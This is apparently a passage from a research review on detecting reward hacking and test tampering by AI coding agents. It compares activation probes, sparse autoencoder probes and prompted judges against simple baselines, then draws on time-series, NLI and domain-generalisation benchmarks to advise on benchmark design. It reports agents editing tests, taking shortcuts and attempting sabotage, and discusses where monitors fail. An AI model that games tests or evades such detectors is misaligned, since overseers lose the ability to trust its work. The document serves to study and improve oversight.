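Every hack in this comparison came from an agent instructed to hack, and every innocent run came from an agent without that instruction, so a detector could score well just by recognising traces of the instruction. Belenky and colleagues controlled for this well by adding, as innocent examples, runs in which the agent received the instruction but did not succeed in hacking. The small network still scored 0.947 and caught 83% of the hacks, so it had learned more than which agents received the instruction.

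They left these runs out of GPT-5.4's test because it rated them very suspicious, with a median of 0.94 compared with 0.05 for ordinary runs. About half of them earned no reward, and Bercovich and colleagues describe those as attempts at tampering, so suspicion of them may often be justified. The others solved the task legitimately. GPT-5.4's ratings for the legitimate solutions alone would show whether it was reacting to the instruction or to the agent's behaviour.

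### A specialised detector and a prompted model

Jiang and colleagues compared a prompted model with simple and specialised detectors. Their runs also used prompts that encouraged shortcuts, because Qwen3-8B took shortcuts in only 0.9% of 4,000 runs without encouragement. The agent could edit the tests in some runs and only read them in others.

The specialised detector reads the agent's activations while the agent writes code, on the assumption that they contain evidence of a shortcut. A simpler detector uses 22 features of the finished files, such as changes to the tests and copied outputs. Another uses only word frequencies. The prompted model was Qwen3-8B itself. Cheating runs were compared with honest runs on the same problem, so a detector could not gain by recognising problems on which cheating is common. The table gives the average AUROC per problem.

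| Detector | All problems | Editable tests | Read-only tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted Qwen3-8B | 0.785 | 0.672 | 0.995 |
| Word frequencies | 0.953 | 0.946 | 0.967 |
| 22 features of the files | 0.985 | 0.991 | 0.973 |
| Probe after "Did you respond truthfully?" | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.998 |
| Activations while writing | 0.987 | 0.981 | 0.997 |
| Activations and the 22 features | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.999 |

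The activation detector beat the prompted model by 0.202 but the 22 features by only 0.002, and even word frequencies did far better than the prompted model. Most of the advantage over prompting therefore probably comes from training on labelled examples. Qwen3-8B is also a weak choice of judge, because the leading models are much stronger.

Combining activations with the 22 features seems to help. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the combined detector caught 99% of the shortcuts, while the truthfulness probes caught 91% to 93%.

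Such small differences in AUROC are hard to interpret because of how the runs were labelled. GPT-5.4 assigned the labels with access to an automatic comparison of the original and final tests, and some of the 22 features come from the same analysis. The simple detector may therefore do well partly because it uses the same evidence as GPT-5.4. In a check of 305 runs, a human annotator with help from a language model agreed with 97% of the labels. If 3% of the labels in each class were wrong, a detector that classified every run correctly would score only 0.97, and a detector could score higher only by reproducing some of GPT-5.4's mistakes. The sample was not designed to measure the overall error rate, so the real limit could be higher or lower.

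### Training on one source and testing on another

Trained detectors have a further advantage when the test runs come from the same source as the training runs. *RH-Detect* compared Qwen3.5-4B fine-tuned on labelled runs with the same model when only prompted. Fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 0.783 to 0.997 when the training and test runs came from the same sources, but the gain was much smaller and less reliable when the test source was left out of training.

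| Source left out of training | Prompted | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| MALT | 0.881 | 0.937 |
| TRACE | 0.716 | 0.742 |
| School of Reward Hacks | 0.869 | 0.729 |
| Average of all six sources | 0.859 | 0.895 |

Fine-tuning won on five of the six sources. It lost badly on the sixth, School of Reward Hacks, which consists of short tasks whose prompts state an exploitable measure of success. Jiang and colleagues saw a similar problem when they applied their activation detector to a different set of coding tasks and its score fell to 0.634. Another version of the detector, which had done slightly worse on the original tasks, scored 0.917 on the new ones.

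MALT and TRACE, which contain long runs of agents using tools, leave more room for improvement than the other sources in *RH-Detect*. The four strongest models with complete results were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on these two than on the rest. However, more than half of the misbehaving MALT runs in the sample must be prompted sabotage, because MALT has too few unprompted cases to fill it. The gap therefore does not cleanly measure how hard unprompted reward hacking is to detect.

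TRACE is synthetic as well. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote its 517 runs, and software engineers then checked them (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026, *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*). GPT-5.2 scored 45% when it judged the runs one at a time and 63% when it could compare several. The score averages the F1 scores for hacked and benign runs, and guessing would give about 50%. Showing a model several runs together is still plain prompting, so a specialised technique that beats only the one-at-a-time version hasn't beaten the best simple baseline.

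### Failed attempts

Benchmark designers also have to decide whether a failed attempt at tampering counts as tampering. MALT counts failed attempts. Jiang and colleagues tested both definitions on problems with editable tests. Detectors trained to recognise attempts ranked them above honest runs with AUROCs between 0.946 and 0.998. Detectors trained to recognise only successful cheating had AUROCs between 0.133 and 0.650 on the same task, because their training data labelled failed attempts as innocent.

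This may help to explain a very poor result for prompting in *BenchShield* (2026). A model given the task, the transcript and the outcome flagged 35% of the reward hacks and 62.5% of the other runs. *BenchShield* attributes this to a lack of evidence in the transcripts, but a detector with no useful evidence should flag both groups equally often. The labels draw on the grader's source code and on records of whether an attempt affected the reward, neither of which the model was given. If many of the other runs contained failed attempts at reward hacking, the model may have detected those attempts correctly and been marked wrong.

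## Four comparisons from other fields in which a simple baseline won

Researchers in other parts of machine learning have had longer to work out why simple baselines do so well, and in four well-documented cases they found four different causes. Researchers tested anomaly detectors for time series on problems that one line of code could solve. Datasets for natural language inference contained a shortcut, a surface feature that predicts the label but isn't what the dataset is meant to test. In image recognition, researchers had compared specialised methods with weak versions of ordinary training. The fourth case, probes built on sparse autoencoders, is the only one in which most of the evidence counts against the technique itself.

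### One line of code

A time series is a sequence of measurements, such as the load on a server every minute, and an anomaly detector must mark the unusual points. Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, examined four popular collections of such series (Yahoo, Numenta, NASA and OMNI). They call a problem trivial if one line of standard MATLAB code solves it. The line may use basic operations, such as the mean or the difference between neighbouring values, but no ready-made learning algorithm.

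One such line is

`diff(TS) > b`

where TS is the series, diff gives the change from each value to the next, and b is a threshold. For the series 10, 11, 10, 12, 40, 11, the changes are 1, −1, 2, 28 and −29, so a threshold of 10 marks only the jump to 40. A longer version compares each change with the average and the spread of the changes in a window of k points:

`abs(diff(TS)) > movmean(abs(diff(TS)), k) + c * movstd(abs(diff(TS)), k) + b`

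Single lines of code like these solved 316 of the 367 Yahoo series, or 86.1%. They solved 66% of the 67 series in the first part of the benchmark, which contains real data, and 91% of the other 300. Wu and Keogh considered the overall figure competitive with most published results. They also thought it was probably about as high as anyone could get, because some of the labels are wrong, which would leave other methods almost no room to improve on it.

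Wu and Keogh used the labels to search for k, c and b separately for each series, and a real detector wouldn't have those labels. This doesn't affect the result for 193 of the solved series (53% of the benchmark), where the search only had to find b. Because a suitable b exists for each of these, every labelled jump must be larger than every unlabelled one, so ranking the points by jump size would give an AUROC of 1 with no fitting. The use of labels matters more for the other 123 solved series, where the search could also adjust the window and the multiplier.

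The NASA series were often easier still. In about half of them, the anomaly differs from the normal values by orders of magnitude. Wu and Keogh judged that perhaps 10% of the examples were even mildly challenging.

Wu and Keogh found three other flaws. Some series contain far too many anomalies, and in a few NASA series one continuous anomaly fills more than half of the test data. Some labels look wrong. Numenta's record of taxi demand in New York has five labelled anomalies, including Thanksgiving and a blizzard, but they found at least seven other events that deserve a label just as much, such as Independence Day. A detector that flagged those events would lose points for false alarms. In the Yahoo and NASA data, anomalies tend to come near the end of a series, probably because many machines run until they fail, so a program that always marks the last point has an excellent chance of being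 right.

Because of these flaws, no score could show that a detector is good. Decades-old methods might match a score of 0.9, and a detector with a perfect score would have reproduced the benchmark's labelling errors.

Wu and Keogh acknowledge that these results don't show the elaborate detectors are useless. In one small comparison on harder data, they took a minute of an electrocardiogram with one irregular heartbeat, which both a deep-learning detector and a much older method could find, and added random noise. The older method still gave its highest score at the irregular heartbeat, but the deep-learning detector did not. One recording is very little evidence, but Wu and Keogh knew of no paper with strong, reproducible evidence that deep learning beats much simpler methods at this task.

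Their replacement benchmark, the UCR Time Series Anomaly Archive, has exactly one anomaly in each test series. They often confirmed the labels with evidence that the detector doesn't see. For example, one anomaly is barely visible in a patient's pulse signal, but an electrocardiogram recorded at the same time shows an abnormal heartbeat. They kept a few problems that one line of code might solve, because some real anomalies are that obvious.

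*PaAno* (2026), which introduces a new detector, uses a later benchmark called TSB-AD that corrects inconsistent labels. The paper describes the restriction to one anomaly per series as an unrealistic assumption, although Wu and Keogh had recommended it. Their rule makes scoring simple, since the detector only has to pick the most likely location. But it doesn't measure how often a detector raises false alarms, which they accept needs a separate test.

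*PaAno* also abandons point adjustment, a scoring rule that credits a detector with an entire anomalous stretch if it marks any point in it. A detector that marks 1% of all points at random has a 63% chance of hitting a 100-point stretch at least once, and it then gets credit for all 100 points. Repairing the data would therefore not have been enough, because the scoring rule could still make random guesses look good.

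### Half of each example

In natural language inference, a program reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. It must decide whether, given the premise, the hypothesis is definitely true (entailment), possibly true (neutral) or definitely false (contradiction). The hypothesis alone should reveal almost nothing about the answer.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses without the premises. Its accuracy was 67.0% on SNLI, a standard natural language inference dataset, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common answer. On the two test sets of the more varied MultiNLI, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for that baseline. Poliak and colleagues found similar biases in several inference datasets at about the same time.

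The clues came from shortcuts that crowd workers took when writing one hypothesis of each kind for each premise. For an entailment, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal" or "beach" with "outdoors". For a neutral hypothesis, they added a purpose or an adjective, which made it longer. Half of the SNLI hypotheses with at least 12 words are neutral. For a contradiction, they often used "no" or "nobody", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity.

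The instructions probably encouraged some of this. In the SNLI instructions, the example premise was "Two dogs are running through a field". The entailment was that there are animals outdoors, and the neutral hypothesis was that some puppies are running to catch a stick.

To see how much the shortcut had helped full models, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test examples into easy ones, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. They then tested three leading models, which read both sentences. The table shows the models' accuracy, in per cent, on the first MultiNLI test set.

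| Model | SNLI, all | SNLI, easy | SNLI, hard | MultiNLI, all | MultiNLI, easy | MultiNLI, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7 | 92.4 | 69.4 | 72.0 | 85.3 | 55.8 |
| ESIM | 85.8 | 92.6 | 71.3 | 74.1 | 86.2 | 59.3 |
| DIIN | 86.5 | 93.4 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 87.6 | 64.1 |

Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the models relied heavily on the shortcut and that the field had overestimated its progress. But the models must have learned more than the shortcut, since a model that copied the hypothesis-only classifier would score 0 on the hard examples. The shortcut inflated the scores without changing the order of the three models, which is the same in every column. It did make the differences between them harder to see. On MultiNLI, DIIN led DAM by 8.3 points on the hard examples and by only 2.3 on the easy ones.

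A partial-input test trains a classifier on a part of the input that shouldn't be enough to predict the label. A high score proves that the dataset contains a shortcut, but a low score doesn't rule one out, because the classifier may be too weak to find the clue, or the clue may also depend on the part it doesn't see. In SNLI, for example, the premise contains every word of the hypothesis in 8.8% of entailments but in only 0.2% of the other examples. If the three labels are equally common, a hypothesis whose words all appear in the premise is an entailment about 96% of the time. A program could exploit that by comparing words, without understanding either sentence, but a classifier that reads only one of the sentences couldn't detect it.

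The repaired quirky datasets have the same limitation, because a detector may still pick up how the model itself sorts the names, even though searching for names no longer works.

Researchers also can't just delete the easy examples. If they removed every contradiction containing "no", the word would mostly remain in entailments and neutral sentences, and it would become a clue that a sentence is not a contradiction. Deletion would also remove legitimate knowledge, such as that a dog is an animal. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing the clues across the labels instead. *HypoNLI* (2020) points out that collecting data more carefully takes more time and money, and tries to reduce the bias during training.

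*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also do well when language models, rather than crowd workers, write the sentences. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences did much better on other models' sentences than on SNLI, which suggests that the models' sentences share patterns that are less common in SNLI. If a tampering benchmark's examples all come from language models, adding a second model as an author may therefore not remove a shortcut.

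Researchers were still trying to counter the original shortcut in 2026. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) gives less weight in training to examples that a hypothesis-only model answers confidently. Leaving out this step lowered accuracy on SNLI by 0.20 percentage points. This small difference is weak evidence about whether the method works, because the SNLI test set contains the same shortcut, and a model that stops using it loses some accuracy on the easy examples. Accuracy on the hard examples would be a better test.

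### Tuning every method with the same care

Domain generalisation means training a classifier on several kinds of data, called domains, so that it works on a kind it has never seen. For instance, a classifier trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons of dogs and guitars might have to recognise them in sketches. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average error on the training examples from all domains together. Specialised methods assume that something stays the same across domains. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), for example, looks for internal features on which the same linear classifier is best in every domain.

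Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared ERM with eight specialised methods on seven image datasets. Every method got the same network architecture and 20 randomly chosen combinations of settings for each test domain. They repeated the study three times, including the search for settings, and trained 45,900 networks in total.

ERM averaged 67.0% accuracy, and the best specialised method, CORAL, averaged 67.2%. The other seven ranged from 65.5% to 67.1%. On four datasets, ERM also beat the best results in earlier papers, by 0.8 to 2.0 percentage points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this to a larger network, stronger data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images), careful tuning and, on one dataset, more training data. They say their result does not refute the earlier work, because the specialised methods might also improve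 with the same changes. They showed that a specialised method's reported lead over ERM may come from how well the researchers implemented ERM.

Choosing settings is a problem here because there are no validation data from the domain that matters. Many papers didn't explain how they chose the settings, so some may have used the test data. That can inflate a result in two ways, the first of which is luck. Suppose a method's true accuracy is 50% with each of 20 combinations of settings, and each measurement has a random error of about 1 percentage point. The best of the 20 will typically score about 52%, which looks like an improvement over a baseline run only once.

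The second is information about which feature to ignore. Colored MNIST consists of coloured handwritten digits, and the relation between colour and label changes from one domain to another. Settings that make the model rely on colour score better on validation data from the training domains, while settings that make it ignore colour score better on the test data. Choosing settings with the test data therefore reveals that colour should be ignored, which the method was supposed to determine.

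Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz measured the effect by choosing the settings in three ways. The last row of the table shows the results of choosing them on the test domain, which they don't consider a valid procedure. They chose the settings on one part of that domain and calculated the scores on another. This removes most of the luck, but the choice of settings still uses information about the test domain.

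| Data used to choose the settings | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST | ERM, all seven | Best specialised method, all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training domains | 52.0 | 51.8 | 67.0 | 67.2 |
| One training domain held out at a time | 34.2 | 36.3 | 63.8 | 64.7 |
| Test domain | 58.5 | 70.2 | 68.9 | 69.4 |

A careless comparison on Colored MNIST could have set IRM's 70.2 from the last row against ERM's 52.0 from the first and reported a lead of 18.2 percentage points. If ERM can also use the test domain to choose its settings, the lead falls to 11.7 points. Without the test domain, IRM leads by only 2.1 points when settings are chosen by holding out one training domain at a time, and not at all when they are chosen on held-out examples. The 11.7-point lead shows that some IRM settings handle the change of colours much better than ERM does, but nobody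 knows how to find them without test data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore call a method incomplete if it doesn't say how to choose its settings.

The tampering studies have a milder form of this problem, because both Roger and colleagues and Daniels and colleagues also used the true labels to make some of their choices.

It is less clear whether the overall tie reflects the methods or the datasets. On two of the seven datasets, there was almost no difference between the methods when settings were chosen using held-out training examples. All nine methods scored between 97.9% and 98.1% on Rotated MNIST, and between 51.5% and 52.0% on Colored MNIST. Scores varied more on DomainNet, but mostly in ERM's favour, with 41.2% for ERM and 35.7% for IRM. Nobody had established the highest achievable score on the other four. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz asked whether ERM already performed as well as any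 method could on these datasets, or whether it and the alternatives were equally bad. The last row of the table suggests that an average improvement of about 2 percentage points was possible, but this is a rough estimate because each method had only 20 attempts.

*Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) responds to the demand that a method should include its own way of choosing settings. It reports that versions of a model with high accuracy on the training domains often do badly on the test domain, and attributes this to misleading correlations in the validation data. It proposes a new selection procedure as part of the method, which makes the comparison with ERM fairer to both.

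### Sparse autoencoders under difficult conditions

In the three cases so far, something other than the specialised techniques explained a tie or a surprisingly good baseline. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tried to rule out such explanations in advance.

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a language model's activations x as a much longer list z in which only a few numbers, called latents, differ from zero. It then reconstructs the activations from that list. One common version learns by minimising

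loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where x̂ is the reconstruction. The first term penalises inaccuracy, and the second pushes most latents towards zero. Many of the resulting latents correspond to a recognisable concept, such as the Byzantine Empire.

An ordinary probe must find a useful direction among thousands of activations. If a few latents already represent the right concepts, a probe trained only on those should need fewer examples and be harder to mislead. Kantamneni and colleagues chose the 16 or 128 latents whose averages differed most between the two classes, then trained a linear classifier on them.

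The researchers collected 113 classification tasks, including whether a headline appeared on the front page and whether one sentence follows from another. For each task, they asked what a practitioner would gain by adding an autoencoder probe to five ordinary methods. The practitioner picks the method that does best on validation data, then measures its AUROC on separate test data. Choosing the method on validation data prevents the error seen in domain generalisation. Someone who built probes from many autoencoders and kept the one with the best test score would probably find an advantage that wasn't real.

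Kantamneni and colleagues expected ordinary probes to win when data were plentiful, so they created conditions in which autoencoder latents should help. When labels were wrong or inputs had changed, they couldn't use validation data to choose a method, so they compared one autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression, an ordinary linear probe.

| Condition | What Kantamneni and colleagues varied | Effect of autoencoder probes |
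|---|---|---|
| Standard | Up to 1,024 balanced examples | Slightly worse |
| Few examples | 2 to 1,024 examples | No average improvement |
| Unequal classes | 5% to 95% positive | No average improvement |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the labels flipped | No advantage over the ordinary probe |
| Changed inputs | Eight tasks, for example with translated text | Often worse than the ordinary probe |

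The new probes scored higher on the validation data for some tasks, up to 40 tasks in a single condition, but choosing them did not raise the average test score.

The translated texts show one way the latents fail. The best latent for detecting the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French prompts. It responded to the English phrase but not the French one, so it was narrower than the concept the probe needed.

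### An advantage that shrank with a better baseline

Kantamneni and colleagues also tried to explain why an earlier study had got a better result with latents. In that study, *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic used classifiers to detect harmful biology questions. On test data translated into other languages and encodings, a classifier that used latents had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for one that used activations. Bricken and colleagues presented the result as preliminary, and it covered only one subject.

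They had also taken each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues read the latents only at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues adopted the same approach on 60 of their tasks, autoencoder probes won 19.6% of the time instead of 2.2%. But the ordinary probes still read only the last token. Adding an ordinary probe that learns which tokens to pay attention to reduced the autoencoder probes' share of wins to 8.7%. More than half of their wins had therefore come from using the whole text, which doesn't require an autoencoder.

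Kantamneni and colleagues also used latents to find faults in datasets, with a similar result. In a task that asks whether a person or an AI system wrote a text, one latent had an AUROC of 0.82 but responded mostly to punctuation. The AI texts were more likely to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. The discovery was useful, but the researchers reached the same conclusion with an ordinary probe by checking which words in a large collection of text activated it most. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the two lead researchers wrote that promising results kept disappearing once they had found a strong baseline, and that they had wanted the autoencoders to win.

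This negative result is stronger evidence against the technique than a loss on function correctness is against tampering detectors. The researchers chose the conditions because the technique's assumption should have helped there. There were only a few training examples, so there was presumably also plenty of room to improve on the ordinary probe. The result is an average over more than a hundred datasets, so a peculiarity of one dataset can't explain it.

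Another test, which involved two of the same researchers, had the same outcome. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in March 2025 that ordinary linear probes recognised users' harmful intentions almost perfectly, even with new kinds of disguised requests. Probes using about 20 latents from a sparse autoencoder learned the training data but did distinctly worse on the new requests. The ordinary probes' near-perfect scores could have hidden an advantage of the specialised probes, but they can't explain why the specialised probes did worse. Ordinary probes trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction also did worse on the new requests, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded information the task needed. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half of the gap. Partly because of these results, the team made research on sparse autoencoders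 a lower priority.

The difficult conditions still did not include the one that matters most for rare misbehaviour, which is very few positive examples alongside many negative ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, point out that earlier studies either reduced both classes together or stopped at 5% positive examples. They trained several kinds of probe on 1 to 10 positive examples and many negative ones. Compared with balanced training sets, the extra negative examples raised the AUROC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonest answers. An experiment that shrinks both classes may therefore underestimate how well a probe can perform in practice, where normal examples are plentiful.

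### What defenders of sparse autoencoders reply

The most common reply is that detection is the wrong task for judging autoencoders. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the negative results all concern concepts specified in advance, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. For these, an ordinary probe can learn directly from the activations, while the autoencoder can only lose information. They think autoencoders are better for discovering concepts that nobody had thought to look for, since an ordinary probe doesn't produce a list of candidates. One example is finding which features of a headline predict how many people click on it.

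This is a reasonable distinction, and Kantamneni and colleagues agree that existing tools made it easier to find dataset faults with latents than without them. But drawing it means giving up the original claim that latents would make better detectors. The new claim still needs the same kind of test, with a time limit and a strong alternative method. For tampering, a natural version would be to give two teams a dataset with a hidden shortcut and see whether the team with the autoencoder finds it sooner.

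Others reply that the earlier tests weren't difficult in the right way. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a system that finds personal information, such as names and addresses, in messages to a Japanese company's AI agents. For privacy reasons, the probes had to train on synthetic messages and then work on real ones. The autoencoder probes outperformed ordinary probes, including ones that learn which tokens to attend to, and their advantage was largest on the real messages.

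Goodfire suggests several reasons why its results differ from those of Kantamneni and colleagues: a larger change between training and test data, a smaller autoencoder, the need to classify each token, and the large share of Japanese text. The last reason fits the "living room" example, because Goodfire trained its autoencoder on both languages. On English text alone, the autoencoder probes did not beat the ordinary ones.

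Even in this favourable case, another simple baseline, a small language model fine-tuned on the same synthetic messages, matched the autoencoder probe when the detector had to mark the exact boundaries of each item and beat it when a partial match was enough. Goodfire argues that probes are still attractive because new ones can be added cheaply to a model that is already running. This advantage in cost and convenience would apply to ordinary probes too.

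The positive and negative studies may not conflict as much as they seem to. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, notes that the studies differ in which tokens they use, how they select latents, and their choice of classifier and baseline. It warns against attributing the disagreement to any one of these differences. It does say that the choice of baseline mattered within Kantamneni and colleagues' study, where the other conditions stayed the same.

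A more technical defence is that current autoencoders are poor at finding a model's real features, and better ones might succeed. There is good evidence for the first claim. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, created artificial activations from known features. Three of four leading autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of these features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well without finding most of the features that produced them.

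Artificial data also let researchers compare latents with ordinary probes when the right answer is known. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), the best autoencoder reached an F1 score of about 0.88 at detecting the true features, compared with 0.974 for ordinary probes. But the probes had many labelled examples, so this doesn't show how the two compare when labels are scarce. Kantamneni and colleagues had raised the possibility that even a perfect set of features would give only a mild advantage.

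*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) offers some support for the hope that better methods will help. An autoencoder computes all its latents in a single step, but it is also possible to search, separately for each text, for the few features that best reconstruct its activations. On eight text-classification datasets, classifiers that used the results of this search did better than ordinary probes, while those that used autoencoder latents at best matched the probes. Describing activations with a few features may therefore be sound even though the usual way of computing those features is not. However, the training and test texts were of the same kind, so the obvious next step is to test the search under the difficult conditions in which autoencoders failed.

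## Tests of whether a benchmark can tell methods apart

Simple baselines have tied with or beaten specialised techniques in many settings, but for different reasons. The table below lists the scores, the ceiling, and whether the data had the structure that the technique assumes. Scores are AUROCs unless marked as percentages. The rows use different tests, so only scores within a row are comparable.

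| Case | Best simple baseline | Best technique | Ceiling | Assumed structure present? | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond programs | 0.90, if training on untrusted negatives counts as simple | 0.93 (2023), 0.985 (2025) | Probably near 1 | Yes | Techniques beat the original baselines, but there is little room to rank the good ones |
| Generated stories | About 0.5 or lower (2023) | 0.86 (2023), 0.961 (2025) | Near 1 | Yes | Probing for evidence of tampering has a real advantage |
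| Text properties | Below the best technique | Above the baselines | Much higher | Traces no, shared cause yes | Probing can work without traces of failed tampering |
| Function correctness | Above every technique | Below the baselines | Probably well above the baselines | Traces no, shared cause unclear | Little about the techniques |
| Quirky Mistral, six easier tasks | 0.998 | 0.888 | At most 1 | Not on every task | No technique could have beaten the baseline |
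| Quirky Mistral, three harder tasks | 0.617 | 0.741 | Not measured | Not checked | Attribution helps on one task |
| Sleeper agents | 0.953, the best of 1,000 random directions | 0.993, also a simple probe | At most 1 | Yes, planted by training | Too easy for ranking probes |
| Liars' Bench | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.93 | Apparently not | Probes did not transfer between kinds of lie |
| Coding shortcuts by Qwen3-8B | 0.985 | 0.987 | Limited by wrong labels | Yes | Activations alone add almost nothing to features of the files |
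| Yahoo time series | 86.1% of series solved | Similar in most published work | Limited by wrong labels | Unclear | The benchmark is too easy |
| Language inference (SNLI) | 67.0% from half the input | 86.5% | Not measured | Not applicable | A shortcut inflates the scores |
| Domain generalisation | 67.0% | 67.2% | Roughly 69% | Unclear | No clear advantage after equal tuning |
| Sparse autoencoders | Ordinary probes | No better on average | Presumably higher when examples were few | Conditions chosen to suit the technique | The failure counts against the technique |

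The evidence is weakest in the ceiling and structure columns. Several studies never estimated a ceiling, and most entries for structure rest on the researchers' own interpretation of their data. Developers of a new benchmark should therefore measure both before anyone compares techniques on it.

### What a failure means

When a specialised technique fails to beat the best simple baseline, the ceiling and the structure determine how to interpret the failure.

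| Baseline and ceiling | Assumed structure | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Both high and close together | Present or absent | The benchmark is too easy |
| Ceiling low | Present or absent | The model lacks the information |
| Wide headroom | Absent | The benchmark did not test the technique |
| Wide headroom | Present | The failure counts against the technique |

How much headroom a benchmark needs depends on the precision of its scores. Suppose a technique would be worth using if it recovered half of the headroom, and the smallest difference the test can reliably detect is 0.07. The headroom then has to be at least 0.14.

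Whether a benchmark is too easy also depends on which detector a new technique has to beat. The diamond programs left plenty of room for improvement over the original baselines, but a new technique can improve on probing for evidence of tampering by at most 0.015. A benchmark can thus be informative at publication and too easy two years later, even if the data don't change.

The sparse autoencoder result belongs in the last row. Function correctness probably belongs in the third, but its ceiling is uncertain, so it could belong in the second.

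When a method wins, the reason it won also needs checking. Probing for evidence of tampering won on the text properties dataset, which lacks the traces the method is meant to find, so its designers' account of why it works can't fully explain the result.

### A ladder of baselines

The tests that need the least compute should come first, because they can reveal a fault before anyone trains a large model. The table shows a suitable order, using the vault programs as an example.

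| Baseline | Application to the vault programs | What a high score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords and length | Count the lines and search for the names of the sensor functions | A surface feature predicts the label |
| Partial input | Hide everything the robber does | Half of the program gives the answer away |
| Activation score, one example at a time | Measure the Mahalanobis distance from trusted programs | Fakes look unusual in some general way |
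| Ordinary fine-tuning | Train on the trusted set | The truth is the natural thing to learn from the easy examples |
| Prompted model | Ask whether the diamond is still there | A capable model understands the tampering |

Designers should train the keyword and partial-input classifiers on the true labels to check whether a shortcut exists at all, and separately on only the trusted set to check whether a detector could find it under the benchmark's rules. They should also train a third version to separate trusted examples from untrusted ones, because several techniques learn from that contrast. On function correctness, this test would have immediately revealed that every trusted function has at most four lines.

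The partial-input test would be particularly interesting on the diamond data, because a classifier that reads only the protector's half of each program might do well. Roger and colleagues excluded programs from the validation set if someone rigged a sensor but the diamond stayed safe, so when the protector's half rigs a sensor, an apparent success is very likely to be fake, whatever the robber does.

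A high score calls for a repair only when it depends on a clue that wouldn't exist outside the benchmark. An agent that cheats on its tests often has to edit a test file, so a search for such edits uses real evidence and belongs among the baselines. A template name or a phrase from the instructions reveals only how the researchers made the data, and they should remove it.

Each technique should also be compared with a baseline that has the same access. If a technique sees the whole batch of test examples before scoring any of them, the simple score used as a baseline should draw on the whole batch too. If the technique can compare several examples at once, the prompted model should also be allowed to.

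### Two ceilings and a positive control

The designer next measures two ceilings, one from a linear probe on the frozen model and one from full fine-tuning. If the probe reaches 0.65 and the fine-tuned model 0.95, the text contains the answer, but the frozen model doesn't represent it in a form that a linear probe can extract. A specialised probe that scores 0.64 has then done about as well as it could, while a technique that retrains the whole network could still score much higher. If both ceilings are low, the designer needs a stronger model, better labels or inputs with more information.

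The ceiling detectors should be trained on the same mix of examples as the techniques. For the diamond data, Roger and colleagues trained them on a set with 40% fake positives, but fake positives made up only 10% of the techniques' untrusted set. Part of the gap between the techniques and the ceiling may come from this difference, not only from the ceiling detectors' access to labels.

A positive control is a dataset on which the technique ought to succeed. Without one, it is hard to tell whether a technique failed because of a bug in the code or because the idea is bad. To test probing for evidence of tampering, one could take the vault programs and make sure that every trick in a perfect swap also appears in many botched ones. If the probe fails even there, either the code has a bug or the technique doesn't do what its designers think.

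The designer can then weaken the structure in steps and see whether the advantage shrinks with it. Daniels and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on six image and text datasets, with three methods that each train two classifiers to disagree. They varied how often the two concepts differ in the unlabelled data, from 10% to 100% of examples. DivDis, which pushes the classifiers towards independence, did best at 50%. D-BAT, which pushes them to disagree everywhere, did best at 100%. The version of ACE that assumes the concepts differ on at least 10% of examples beat the other methods at 10% but got worse as the share rose.

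A benchmark with a single fixed share would have shown only one of these methods at its best. The full series shows where each method works, which is more useful than a ranking.

### One difficulty at a time

The generated stories show why difficulty settings should change one at a time. Two techniques solved the easy version completely, while the best reported score on the main version in 2023 was 0.86. But the two versions differ in several ways, so we can't tell which difference made the main version hard. The version that only removes the very plain English from the trusted stories allows a cleaner comparison, because any change in scores must come from that feature or from chance.

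For a tampering benchmark, the most useful settings to vary are probably the share of fakes, the number of failed attempts, the distance between trusted and untrusted examples, and the accuracy of the measurement predictor. Changing these four settings one at a time takes five datasets, including the original, while testing every combination of two levels per setting would take 16. Changing one setting at a time can miss interactions. For example, a lack of failed attempts might matter only when the predictor is poor. A designer who suspects such an interaction can add a dataset with that combination.

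### Several models and equal tuning

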